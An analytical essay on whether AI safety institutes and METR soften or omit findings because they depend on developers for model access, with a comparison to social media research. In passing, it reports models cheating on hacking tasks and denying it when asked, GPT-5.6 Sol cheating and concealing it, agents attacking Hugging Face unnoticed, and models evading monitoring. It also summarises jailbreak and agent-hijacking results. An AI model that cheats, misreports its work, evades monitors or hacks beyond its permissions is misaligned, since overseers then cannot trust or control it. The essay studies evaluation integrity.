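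Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, also linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the interruption lasted 17 days and warn that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

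An unreliable supply of models could make an evaluator more candid. In the earlier calculation, a 5% risk of losing future access worth 90 outweighed a finding worth 4. Suppose a foreign government adds a 20% chance, each round, of ending access for its own reasons. Then δ falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and future access is worth about 26. The same 5% risk is now an expected loss of only 1.3, which is less than the finding is worth, so the evaluator publishes. However, UK AISI might come to believe that criticising American companies would annoy the US government. If that raised the risk of losing access for publishing above about 16%, it would again keep quiet.

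CAISI probably depends less on developers' goodwill than UK AISI does, and more on the politicians above it, because its own government has leverage over the developers. By July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). A developer that needs the White House to approve its customers can hardly refuse to let CAISI test its models.

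Institutes in other countries can also depend on fellow institutes for test results. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by an international network of ten institutes and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute designed tasks on fraud and phishing for one of the tests, but there is no record of it running a model. If the leading institutes left out an awkward result, an institute in Kenya's position might never see it.

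### What ministers want

Ministers can want both safe AI and investment from AI companies. These aims conflict when an institute finds a serious flaw in the product of a company that is considering a new office or data centre in their country.

In Britain, an AI minister serves in both the Cabinet Office and the department for business and trade. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to that minister, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face break-in. She also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. ARIA doesn't test models for UK AISI, so Clifford's role is not evidence of softened findings, but it does show how closely British AI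 policymakers and AI companies can be connected.

The minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the business committee later that month that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)). UK AISI said in October that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. An institute that relies on developers' cooperation has an obvious reason to say so, though setting requirements is also not its job.

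Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to help build a British industry of private AI testers, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. That would make the institute less reliant on early access. But it would also give the institute an industry to promote, and that industry's largest customers may include the developers whose models the institute tests.

American officials have been more open about what they want from a report. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and announced that "American AI dominates". His department would have found it hard to publish the opposite conclusion with equal enthusiasm. CAISI's staff may have tested the models impartially and still known which result Lutnick would celebrate.

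### What national security keeps secret

An institute that learns how a model can break into a bank has a good reason not to publish the details. But secrecy can also hide the existence of a finding, or even the rules of the test.

In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It did not release the document, the measures it would use or the date companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

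The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued for them. The government handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". A reader who doesn't know what a model had to do to pass can't learn much from hearing that it passed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that high-stakes decisions about AI should rest on verifiable evidence rather than faith in institutions.

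Security concerns also give institutes a reason to publicise flaws in a rival country's models, since a warning may stop companies at home from using them. These concerns can therefore lead an institute to stay silent about domestic models while speaking openly about foreign ones, even if no developer has threatened it.

### The record of published tests

The two institutes' first joint reports on named models were about American ones. In November 2024 they published tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about four weeks after Anthropic released it. The American team tried to get around the model's safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks and succeeded in most cases. The report added that other AI systems had similar weaknesses. In December they published tests of OpenAI's o1, which solved 45% of a set of public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison.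 Both reports warned against treating the results as a verdict on whether the model was safe to release.

In January 2025 the American institute published a study of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material such as an email so that an AI agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. New attacks raised the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%. This result is about as unfavourable as any in the table below, which covers the institutes' main reports on particular models and some of UK AISI's surveys of the field.

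| Date | Institute | Model and developer's country | Named? | Compared with rivals? | Unfavourable conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | UK | Five models, countries undisclosed | No, colours instead | Yes | Yes: all were easy to jailbreak |
| Nov 2024 | Both | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US | Yes | Yes | In part: safeguards were easy to bypass |
| Dec 2024 | Both | o1, US | Yes | Yes | Largely no |
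| Jan 2025 | US | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US | Yes | No | Yes: easy to hijack |
| Sept 2025 | US | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, China | Yes | Yes | Yes, on almost everything |
| Dec 2025 | US | Kimi K2 Thinking, China | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Dec 2025 | UK | Trends across more than 30 models | Generally not | In aggregate | Yes: a jailbreak for every system tested |
| 8 July 2026 | US | GLM-5.2, China | Yes | Yes | Mixed |
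| 23 July 2026 | Both | Kimi K3, China | Yes | Yes, but the text doesn't name the US models | Mostly |
| 2026 | UK | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, China | Yes | Yes, with closed models that the summary doesn't name | No: they were catching up |
| 2 Dec 2026 | UK | Models in pre-release testing | Not in the summary | Over time | Yes: they were becoming harder to monitor |

In summer 2026, UK AISI also tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

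UK AISI has been willing to publish bad news about models it needs permission to test. Its newest report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), draws on pre-release tests and appeared less than two months after the White House restored the institute's access. The report mentions an incident in the institute's own testing, which an institute concerned mainly with appearances would probably have left out.

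But most of this criticism covers several developers at once. A finding that all five models cheated gives customers no reason to switch companies. UK AISI may prefer surveys because trends matter more to policy than the faults of one model, which will be out of date in a few months. Surveys are also the safest way to criticise companies whose cooperation the institute needs.

There are exceptions, such as UK AISI's comparison of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which named both models.

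### Are the institutes franker about Chinese models?

Seven reports in the table are mainly about a named model and involve the American institute. The three on American models appeared between November 2024 and January 2025, and the four on Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026. CAISI seems to have published no comparable report on an American model since it changed its name.

The pattern is striking, but the reports on American models came from the Biden administration and those on Chinese models from the Trump administration. The table therefore can't show whether the institute favours its own country's companies or is following new instructions.

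NIST announced that DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but its evidence was only that one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for a similar level of performance. CAISI also counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. NIST mentioned no matching test in the announcement for narratives favoured by the US government.

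CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, contains a better example. Kimi beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on seven of the eight benchmarks in CAISI's table. Its score of 93.1 on one mathematics test was the highest of any model listed, ahead of GPT-5. In the key findings, CAISI says that Kimi improved on earlier open-weight models, but it mentions gpt-oss by name only when comparing downloads, where Kimi did much worse. CAISI didn't hide the scores, but someone who read only the text would get a less favourable impression of Kimi than someone who studied the table.

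CAISI's later report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is much more even-handed. CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and all its attempts to hijack the model with publicly available attacks failed. It also took two steps that a tester looking for reasons to mark the model down would not have taken. It used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, without which the scores would have been 5–10% lower, and it reproduced some of the company's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly.

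Both reports covered Chinese models, and CAISI needed no permission for either, so neither factor can explain why the tone improved. GLM-5.2 may have been a better model than its predecessors, and CAISI may have become more careful after the publicity around DeepSeek.

The main finding of *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performs far below the best models at hacking. On a benchmark of 41 real flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the most capable models did so in about 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

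Those figures are bad for Moonshot's reputation, but for someone worried about AI-assisted hacking, the American figures are the more alarming ones. The institutes could have used the same data to write this:

> With their outer safeguards switched off, the most capable American models completed most of a simulated attack on a company network. A new Chinese model is less capable but will soon be available for anyone to download.

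The published version is accurate, and Kimi K3 was its subject. It also explains that the public versions of the American models have those safeguards switched on. But no report in the table since January 2025 gives a named American model's hacking ability the same prominence.

### Explanations that don't involve softening

Evaluators don't need a developer's permission to test an open-weight model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai could not have stopped the test or edited the report. This explains why it is easier to publish on Chinese models, many of which are open-weight. It doesn't fully explain the lack of reports on American models, because CAISI was able to publish scores for closed American models, at least when it was using them for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report includes a detailed table of scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. For the capability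 tests, CAISI used versions of these models with the outer safeguards disabled, which probably required the developers' help.

Running a downloaded model also affects the safety results. CAISI tested the American models' safeguards as deployed to the public, including extra filters that the developers run alongside the model. It tested GLM-5.2 without any filters that Z.ai may use in its own service, and warned that Z.ai's service might give different results. The comparison is fair for anyone who plans to download the model, since they wouldn't have those filters either, but it is less fair as a judgement of how responsible the developers are.

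**Domestic findings may go to the developer privately.** In September 2025, less than three weeks before the DeepSeek report, CAISI announced that it had found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could have combined them with a known weakness to take over the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the two flaws within one business day. Cavanaugh and Camilleri likewise credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release.

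Suppose an institute finds ten flaws in an American model and ten in a Chinese one. The institute tells the American developer before release, and the developer fixes eight, so the public report lists two. The institute sees the Chinese model only after its release and lists all ten. The reports would differ greatly even if the same honest person had written both. The eight fixes make customers safer, but the public learns less about how carefully the American developer worked.

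Ministers may also receive private reports. A minister who knows that a model is dangerous can act, but voters can't judge whether the minister should have acted unless someone later publishes the finding.

**The models may really differ.** DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Slanted wording can't produce a gap of that size, although a slanted choice of tests might. Anyone with enough computing power can download the Chinese models and repeat the public tests. On one of CAISI's private benchmarks, GLM-5.2 did much worse than Z.ai's description of the model would suggest. Outsiders can't check whether that test was fair, but GLM-5.2 also trailed the American models on a public software benchmark, which makes CAISI's result more believable.

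CAISI published on Chinese models because the Action Plan required it to. This public instruction explains the choice of subjects better than dependence on access does. The choice still biases what the public learns, because an official who controls only the topics can make one country's models look worse without changing any results.

Together these explanations could account for most of the pattern. They fit the Kimi K2 report least well, because CAISI already had the gpt-oss scores and needed no permission to discuss them. Even there, CAISI may have had limited space and thought that comparisons with the best American models mattered more.

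### Testimony from inside

Staff of the two institutes have said little in public about pressure on their findings. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in September that the institute did not have Anthropic's new model, which suggests he was willing to risk offending the company. But he was talking about access, not about how the institute words its conclusions.

The parliamentary evidence concerns UK AISI's powers. The business committee calls the institute's work invaluable and does not accuse it of hiding anything, but worries that its cooperation with companies could fail when it matters most. The September interruption, which happened during the committee's inquiry, supports that concern.

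The lack of complaints from staff is only weak evidence that nobody has softened a finding, because civil servants have duties of confidentiality and some of the work is secret. The committee also lists poor protection for whistleblowers as one of ten gaps.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The most useful comparison would use models that give an institute only one of two reasons to be lenient: the developer is from its own country, or the institute depends on the developer for access. An American open-weight model could provide the first case if its developer has no testing agreement with CAISI. OpenAI could respond to a harsh report on gpt-oss by restricting access to its closed models, so CAISI might be careful even with a model that it can download. A closed Chinese model that an institute can test only with the company's consent would provide the second case.

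| Explanation | Report on an American open model whose developer has no agreement | Report on a closed Chinese model, tested by consent |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing access | Blunt | Mild |
| Protection of domestic companies | Mild, or never published | Blunt |
| Orders to publish on China | Probably no report | Published |
| Private repair before release | Blunt, if the institute saw the model only after release | Fewer flaws, because the company had fixed some |
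| Real differences between models | As good or bad as independent tests suggest | As good or bad as independent tests suggest |

UK AISI provides a natural version of this test because nearly all the frontier models it examines come from the United States or China. If institutes mainly protect their own country's companies, UK AISI has little reason to treat OpenAI more gently than DeepSeek. Its summary comparing open and closed models names the two Chinese open models but none of the closed ones. This fits a concern about access better than national loyalty, though it would also fit a wish not to embarrass an ally. Google DeepMind is harder to classify as domestic or foreign because it has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

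The institutes could settle some of the uncertainty by publishing a list of every model they test, with a date by which they will release at least a short conclusion. Six months after a model's release, they could also publish how many flaws they reported privately, how serious those flaws were and how many the developer fixed. If the private reports were as critical of American models as the public ones are of Chinese models, private reporting would explain most of the difference in public criticism.

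Drafts would be the most direct evidence. Someone with access to both institutes' files could compare what the testers first wrote with what ministers or developers later approved, and check whether the changes went in the same direction for both countries' models. The British committee could ask to see the drafts in confidence. Its chair, Liam Byrne, has already made a similar request to Anthropic over METR's redacted evidence. Records requests are another route in the United States, but they may not reveal much, judging by the 132 pages about the testing framework. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft American law that would have CAISI license private evaluators. If the law passes, CAISI's drafts will matter more, because CAISI would set the standard of independence for other evaluators.

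## Reading a report for softened or missing findings

Few readers will ever see an evaluator's drafts. They can still learn a good deal by comparing the published report with other documents, in this order:

1. Read the terms. Find out who could veto or edit the report, and whether it has a redaction statement.
2. Compare the scope that the evaluator announced with the one it covered.
3. Read the developer's own account of the same test.
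4. Compare earlier versions with the final one.
5. Check the summary against the results.
6. Go back to the report if something later goes wrong.

It helps to save copies of everything at the start, because some of these documents change. OpenAI added a section to its GPT-5 system card in April 2026, more than eight months after the model's release.

### Who could have changed the text

METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its June summary of tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

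When a developer has such a right, criticism in the report is good evidence of a problem, but the absence of criticism is much weaker evidence that there are no problems. If the report has no redaction statement, the reader should assume that the developer may have removed something.

METR's GPT-5 report of August 2025 also came with an assurance that redactions had not affected its conclusions or tone. Replying to a reader on the forum LessWrong, METR's Lucas Sato listed what was missing:

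- details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August, six days before publication.

The checklist is the most important of these. METR used it to ask OpenAI about matters such as how the model had been trained, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. So METR's conclusions relied partly on answers that the public can't read in full.

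OpenAI's system card fills some of the gap by summarizing the company's answers, including that there was no "direct training pressure" on GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning. A careful reader would want the original wording, because training can also encourage a model to hide things indirectly. Nothing here suggests that METR concealed a criticism. But unlike a general assurance, the list lets readers see which conclusions depend on the missing material.

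### What the evaluator set out to test

A reader can look for missing findings by comparing the risks a report covers with those named in the evaluator's announcement, or in its last report on the same developer. In August 2025 METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be able to sabotage AI development. Three months later, METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max left out general sabotage of AI companies. Someone who read only the overall verdict, that the new model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, could easily assume that the verdict still covered sabotage.

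METR disclosed the omission. It had struggled to decide which kinds of sabotage to include, and thought a convincing assessment might require much closer collaboration with the developer. Its later work supports this explanation, since it did assess sabotage in March 2026, when Anthropic gave it an unredacted report on the subject to review.

Dates also need checking. The Hugging Face investigation officially covered eighteen days, but according to METR the investigators concentrated mostly on the last seven.

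### Two accounts of the same events

OpenAI disclosed in its own report on the Hugging Face break-in that it hadn't known about its agents' attack until about a week afterwards, as Forlini reported. METR's independent report omits this fact, one of the most damaging about the company. An internal OpenAI monitor raised an alert on 19 July, six days after the end of the period METR studied, and METR's scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation. But METR's report quotes the agents' messages to one another, which OpenAI's report leaves out.

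Small differences in wording can also matter. METR wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI made a stronger claim in its system card, that the model did not reach even "High", the next threshold down. METR may well have agreed, but its statement doesn't confirm OpenAI's.

Sometimes the comparison is reassuring. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* credits OpenAI with describing the model's cheating in its system card. The GPT-5 card includes METR's complaint that it got access after the best time to act on any serious risk its tests might have found. A developer trying to hide criticism would probably have left the complaint out.

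### Earlier versions

METR published both its original and updated May 2026 reviews of Anthropic's section on automated research, which is rare. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five did not at first choose "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five again and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

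METR called this a significant issue in its original review. It removed the point from the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), because it expected Anthropic to correct the claim. In the updated summary, METR says it had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, and it explains only in a footnote that this assumes the correction. A reader who skipped the footnote and the appendix would think better of Anthropic's original report than METR did.

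This pair of documents shows what Anthropic was expected to fix, but not what it may have persuaded METR to change. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, then finished both versions on 27 April. The appendix compares the two finished versions, but doesn't compare either with the draft. The same limitation applies to the two reviews that METR (2026) published in March, which covered successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage report.

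### The summary and the results

A reader should look at the tables before the summary, because words are easier to slant than numbers. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) reports two experiments on how people communicate estimates. In one, academic researchers described findings to policymakers. People with an incentive to persuade were 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to use words instead of numbers. Experts also slanted their words more than their numbers. CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking may be an example, since its text was less flattering than its table.

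METR's updated May review has a smaller mismatch between its table and its summary. The table shows that METR agreed with four of Anthropic's claims and was uncertain about a fifth, which was that the model's inability to fully automate research was enough to consider the risk low. The summary explains METR's objection to this inference but omits its uncertainty about the claim.

It also helps to trace each conclusion to its evidence. METR's main measure of a model's ability is its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its measured time horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating.

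| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals mainly on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Readers can't confirm that conclusion from the table, so they have to rely on METR's reading of the other evidence. If METR had published only the first row, readers would have seen a reassuring number and had no reason to doubt it.

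### What came out later

In the same June post, METR called it "a reassuring sign" that OpenAI had detected the model's cheating and concealment and reported them. METR thought this suggested OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. About two weeks later, GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models that attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI noticing.

The June judgement now looks too optimistic, but this doesn't mean METR softened it. OpenAI said that a more capable unreleased model also took part, and that because of the test, the models were less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks. METR had warned in June that models might learn to evade monitoring, and that an ordinary pre-release test couldn't rule this out.

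The reader needs to find out what the evaluator knew when it published. METR's reassurance would have been misleading if METR had already known that the monitoring had failed, but OpenAI itself did not discover its role in the attack until 20 July.

### Patterns across many reports

Researchers could also look for softening across many reports, as they did with stock analysts' forecasts. For example, they could compare outside evaluators' conclusions with and without the developer's involvement, measure hedging in the evaluators' reports, or look for suspicious bunching or delays. Nobody seems to have published a study that does either of the first two, but it is less certain that nobody has looked for bunching or delays.

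Researchers could compare how often reports produced with the developer's involvement and reports produced without it reach unfavourable conclusions. Similar comparisons in other fields have found large differences. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a review of nutrition research in which studies fully funded by industry were seven times more likely than studies without industry money to reach a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion. That result is about funding, and access might have a larger or smaller effect.

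The closest study in AI is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which compares the topics that developers and third parties cover. It doesn't test whether evaluators reach milder conclusions when they work with a developer. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) would make such a test easier, because it labels each reported score as first-party, third-party or collaborative.

**Results just below a danger threshold.** Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model succeeds in at least 20% of attacks. Of 15 published results within two percentage points of that threshold, 12 are below it and 3 are above. If each result were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of 12 or more falling below would be less than 2%. Evaluators might have chosen methods that kept the scores down, but the developer might also have improved its models until they passed, as the threshold was meant to encourage.

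Many AI thresholds aren't numbers, which limits this check. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, depends on whether a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

A related check is to repeat a test with several reasonable methods and see where the published score falls in the range of results. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) did this for models that turn text into numbers for uses such as search. Most of the published scores it examined were above the median score across different prompts, possibly without any intent to mislead. In a test of dangerous abilities, scores low in the range would be the suspicious ones.

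Some evaluators publish such a range. METR's main estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes. The estimate was about 5 hours 15 minutes when METR counted cheating as success and dropped seven faulty tasks. With OpenAI's Codex software, it was less than an hour. METR explained why none of these choices would have changed its conclusion.

Readers can check whether critical reports take longer to publish than favorable ones, ideally counting from the day the developer receives a draft. METR sent OpenAI its mostly reassuring report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days before publication. Its critical May review of Anthropic's report took 24 days from draft to publication, going by the date on METR's *Updates* page. Two reports can't establish a pattern, and other differences could explain the gap. METR presumably timed the first to match the model's release, and the second required two versions.

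A proper study would also have to include drafts that never became reports. Otherwise it would leave out the longest delays of all.

A program can look for hedging by counting the sentences that contain words such as "might", "perhaps" or "unclear". *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) provides word lists for this, though it uses them on arguments written by AI models. The lists would need some changes, because they include "I think", for example, while METR's teams write "we think".

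A high count of hedged sentences means little by itself. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examined reports from tools that help companies check whether their AI systems comply with European law, and found that an average of 65% of sentences were hedged. Some of this hedging was appropriate, because compliance can depend on facts the tool doesn't have.

Comparing hedging within a report is more useful. If an evaluator hedges 28 of 40 sentences about a developer's failures but only 12 of 40 about its successes, it may be applying a double standard. Someone still has to read the sentences, because hedging a reassuring claim makes a report harsher, and a simple count would treat it as softening. For example, METR wrote that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was unlikely to have hidden its abilities, but added that "we are not as confident as we'd like to be".

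### How many reports a comparison needs

Suppose 60% of reports written without the developer's involvement are unfavourable, against 30% of partnered ones. That is a large gap, but researchers would need about 42 reports in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The calculation is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² / (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 42

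Here 0.45 is the average of the two shares, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a smaller gap takes many more reports. Each group would need 93 reports if the uninvolved share were 50%, and 356 if it were 40%.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists twelve partnered evaluation reports and three with no company involvement. With so few reports, an exact test would detect a difference between unfavourable rates of 60% and 30% only about 11% of the time. Even if all three reports without company involvement were unfavourable, the difference would be statistically significant only if at most three of the twelve partnered reports were unfavourable.

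More partnered reports would hardly help. Even if researchers knew the partnered share exactly, three uninvolved reports would give them only about a 22% chance of detecting the gap. METR took three and a half years to produce those three, and at that rate it would need 49 years to produce 42.

Researchers could pool reports from several evaluators, but they would first have to define an unfavourable conclusion. Some reports are hard to classify. For example, METR wrote in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol that the model was not critically dangerous and that it cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. Researchers should decide how to classify such mixed conclusions before reading the reports, and the people doing the classifying should not know who wrote each conclusion or which developer was involved.

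### Other explanations for a gap

Even in a larger sample, a difference between METR's uninvolved and partnered reports could come from the models themselves, because the uninvolved reports are all about Chinese models and the partnered ones are all about American models. The government institutes' record has much the same problem.

Developers may also choose models they expect to do well when they invite evaluators, which would make partnered reports milder even if every evaluator is candid. But evaluators with deeper access can find more problems, which could make partnered reports look harsher and hide any softening.

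The best comparison would hold the model and the evaluator constant. One team from an evaluator could test a model in partnership with its developer, and a second team could later run the same tests on the public version without involving the developer. If the second team's wording was consistently blunter about similar results, differences between models could not explain it. The evaluator would have to publish both reports and prevent the teams from seeing each other's drafts.

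### Innocent reasons for mild wording

Evaluators also worry that readers will draw the wrong lesson. In notes on scientific communication, METR (2025) described how it chose a headline for a study in which experienced software developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. METR feared people would conclude that AI tools were useless in general, which many of its researchers did not believe. It considered emphasising a different result, that the developers had overestimated how much AI sped them up. This result had stronger evidence, and METR thought it was more likely to hold in other settings.

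In the end, METR put the slowdown in the title of its main graph, because the result was real and deserved to be stated clearly. It also added details about the developers and their projects to discourage readers from generalising too far. Many people had applied an earlier paper's findings about certain software tasks to every kind of work, and METR wished it had made the limits clearer.

METR was free to publish this study as it liked and was still tempted to play down an awkward result, so similar choices in a partnered report don't have to come from fear of losing access. METR's own studies could also serve as a baseline for its partnered reports. If it hedges both about equally, access dependence is probably not the main reason for the hedging. Any comparison over time should allow for METR's decision to add more caveats after readers misunderstood it.

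### What one report can reveal

A single report can show that the developer had a veto, that a promised topic is missing, or that the summary is milder than the table. Readers can trust the report less for these reasons without knowing anyone's motives. But one discrepancy is weak evidence of deliberate softening. If 10% of reports were deliberately softened, and a mismatch between summary and table appeared in 40% of those and 20% of the rest, a report with a mismatch would have only an 18% chance of having been deliberately softened.

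A report can also pass every check and leave out something important. In the withheld version of the invented network test, the summary and the table would agree, and nothing in the report would indicate the disabled activity log. A reader could learn about it only from the developer's account, a later incident or a person who had seen the records.

When a check turns up a gap, the simplest next step is to ask the evaluator a specific question, such as whether the developer asked it to drop a particular topic. Sato's reply about GPT-5 shows that this can work. An evaluator that isn't allowed to answer can at least say so, which tells the reader that its terms restrict what it can disclose.

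## What happened when social media researchers relied on platforms' permission

For years, social media researchers could study the largest platforms only with data the companies chose to share, and AI evaluators have the same problem. The European Union has tried to solve it for social media researchers by law. Since October 2025, they have been able to ask a regulator to order a platform to give them internal data, but regulators had not approved any applications by mid-September 2026.

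### Access that companies could switch off

From about 2010, many platforms offered free application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a researcher's software request posts and other data automatically. In *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action*, Samuel (2025) credits Twitter's free API with more than 17,500 academic papers between 2020 and 2023.

Platforms also had reasons to be careful. In 2018 the public learned that an academic's app had collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook then closed much of its API and backed a new programme, Social Science One, in which academics would choose the projects and Facebook would supply the data.

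Researchers waited almost two years for useful data from Facebook (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, 2025). About half of the data was missing when it arrived, which Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues attribute to production errors (*Post-Post-API Age*, 2025). Facebook admitted in September 2021 that it had left out roughly half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not detect. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had noticed the problem by comparing the private dataset with Facebook's published figures. Researchers had been using the data for more than a year. Nothing suggests that Facebook left the users out deliberately.

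Researchers who worked outside the official programmes risked being punished with the loss of their approved access. New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political ads Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, and they also lost access to its official research tools. The company said that the extension collected information about people who had not consented, and that it was acting in line with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC replied that the order allowed Facebook to make exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

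Later closures affected everyone. Twitter, now X, ended free access in 2023. Mimizuka and colleagues give prices of up to $5,000 a month for a million posts, and Samuel says access can cost more than $42,000 a month. In August 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, shut down CrowdTangle, which researchers had used to follow viral posts on Facebook and Instagram. These decisions were probably not aimed at particular critics, since language models had made platforms' data more valuable, as Mimizuka and colleagues point out. But closing access to everyone can still end a project critical of the platform as effectively as a targeted ban.

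### The lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

X went further in July 2023 and sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had published reports on hate speech and misinformation on the platform. X alleged that CCDH had broken the platform's terms of service by scraping posts (collecting them with software) and that the reports had cost X tens of millions of dollars in advertising revenue.

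A federal judge, Charles Breyer, dismissed X's lawsuit against CCDH in March 2024. According to MediaPost's *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers*, he ruled that X had sued to penalise CCDH for its negative reports, and X argued on appeal that the case was about data security. The appeal judges seemed sceptical at a hearing on 30 September 2026, and one doubted that X could hold nonprofits liable for publishing true information, as Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported. The appeal court does not appear to have ruled since.

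A company can lose such a case and still discourage research. Samuel cites a 2023 survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, in which researchers reported cancelling, suspending or changing more than 100 studies of X. Most cited a fear of being sued. The survey is better evidence of a chilling effect than anything yet available about AI evaluators, because it counts changes to real projects.

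In the *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, 43% of 116 respondents were concerned about legal, personal or safety repercussions from research on large platforms. In a Danish survey by the Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy, 51% of respondents had avoided particular platforms because they couldn't get the data.

None of these results measures how many researchers have softened a finding because they feared losing access. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that this fear may deter people from publishing, but their paper is an argument about industry influence, not a survey. The Irish survey recruited people through research networks and word of mouth, so its respondents may be unusually worried or committed.

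### The 2020 election studies

In 2020 Facebook invited a group of academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. The academics knew that people would question their independence, so they agreed on some protections:

- Facebook paid for the research, but the academics accepted no money from it.
- They registered their plans before the studies began.
- An outside academic led every paper, and the academics had the final say on methods and interpretation.
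- Company staff outside the research team were not supposed to see results until a few weeks before publication.
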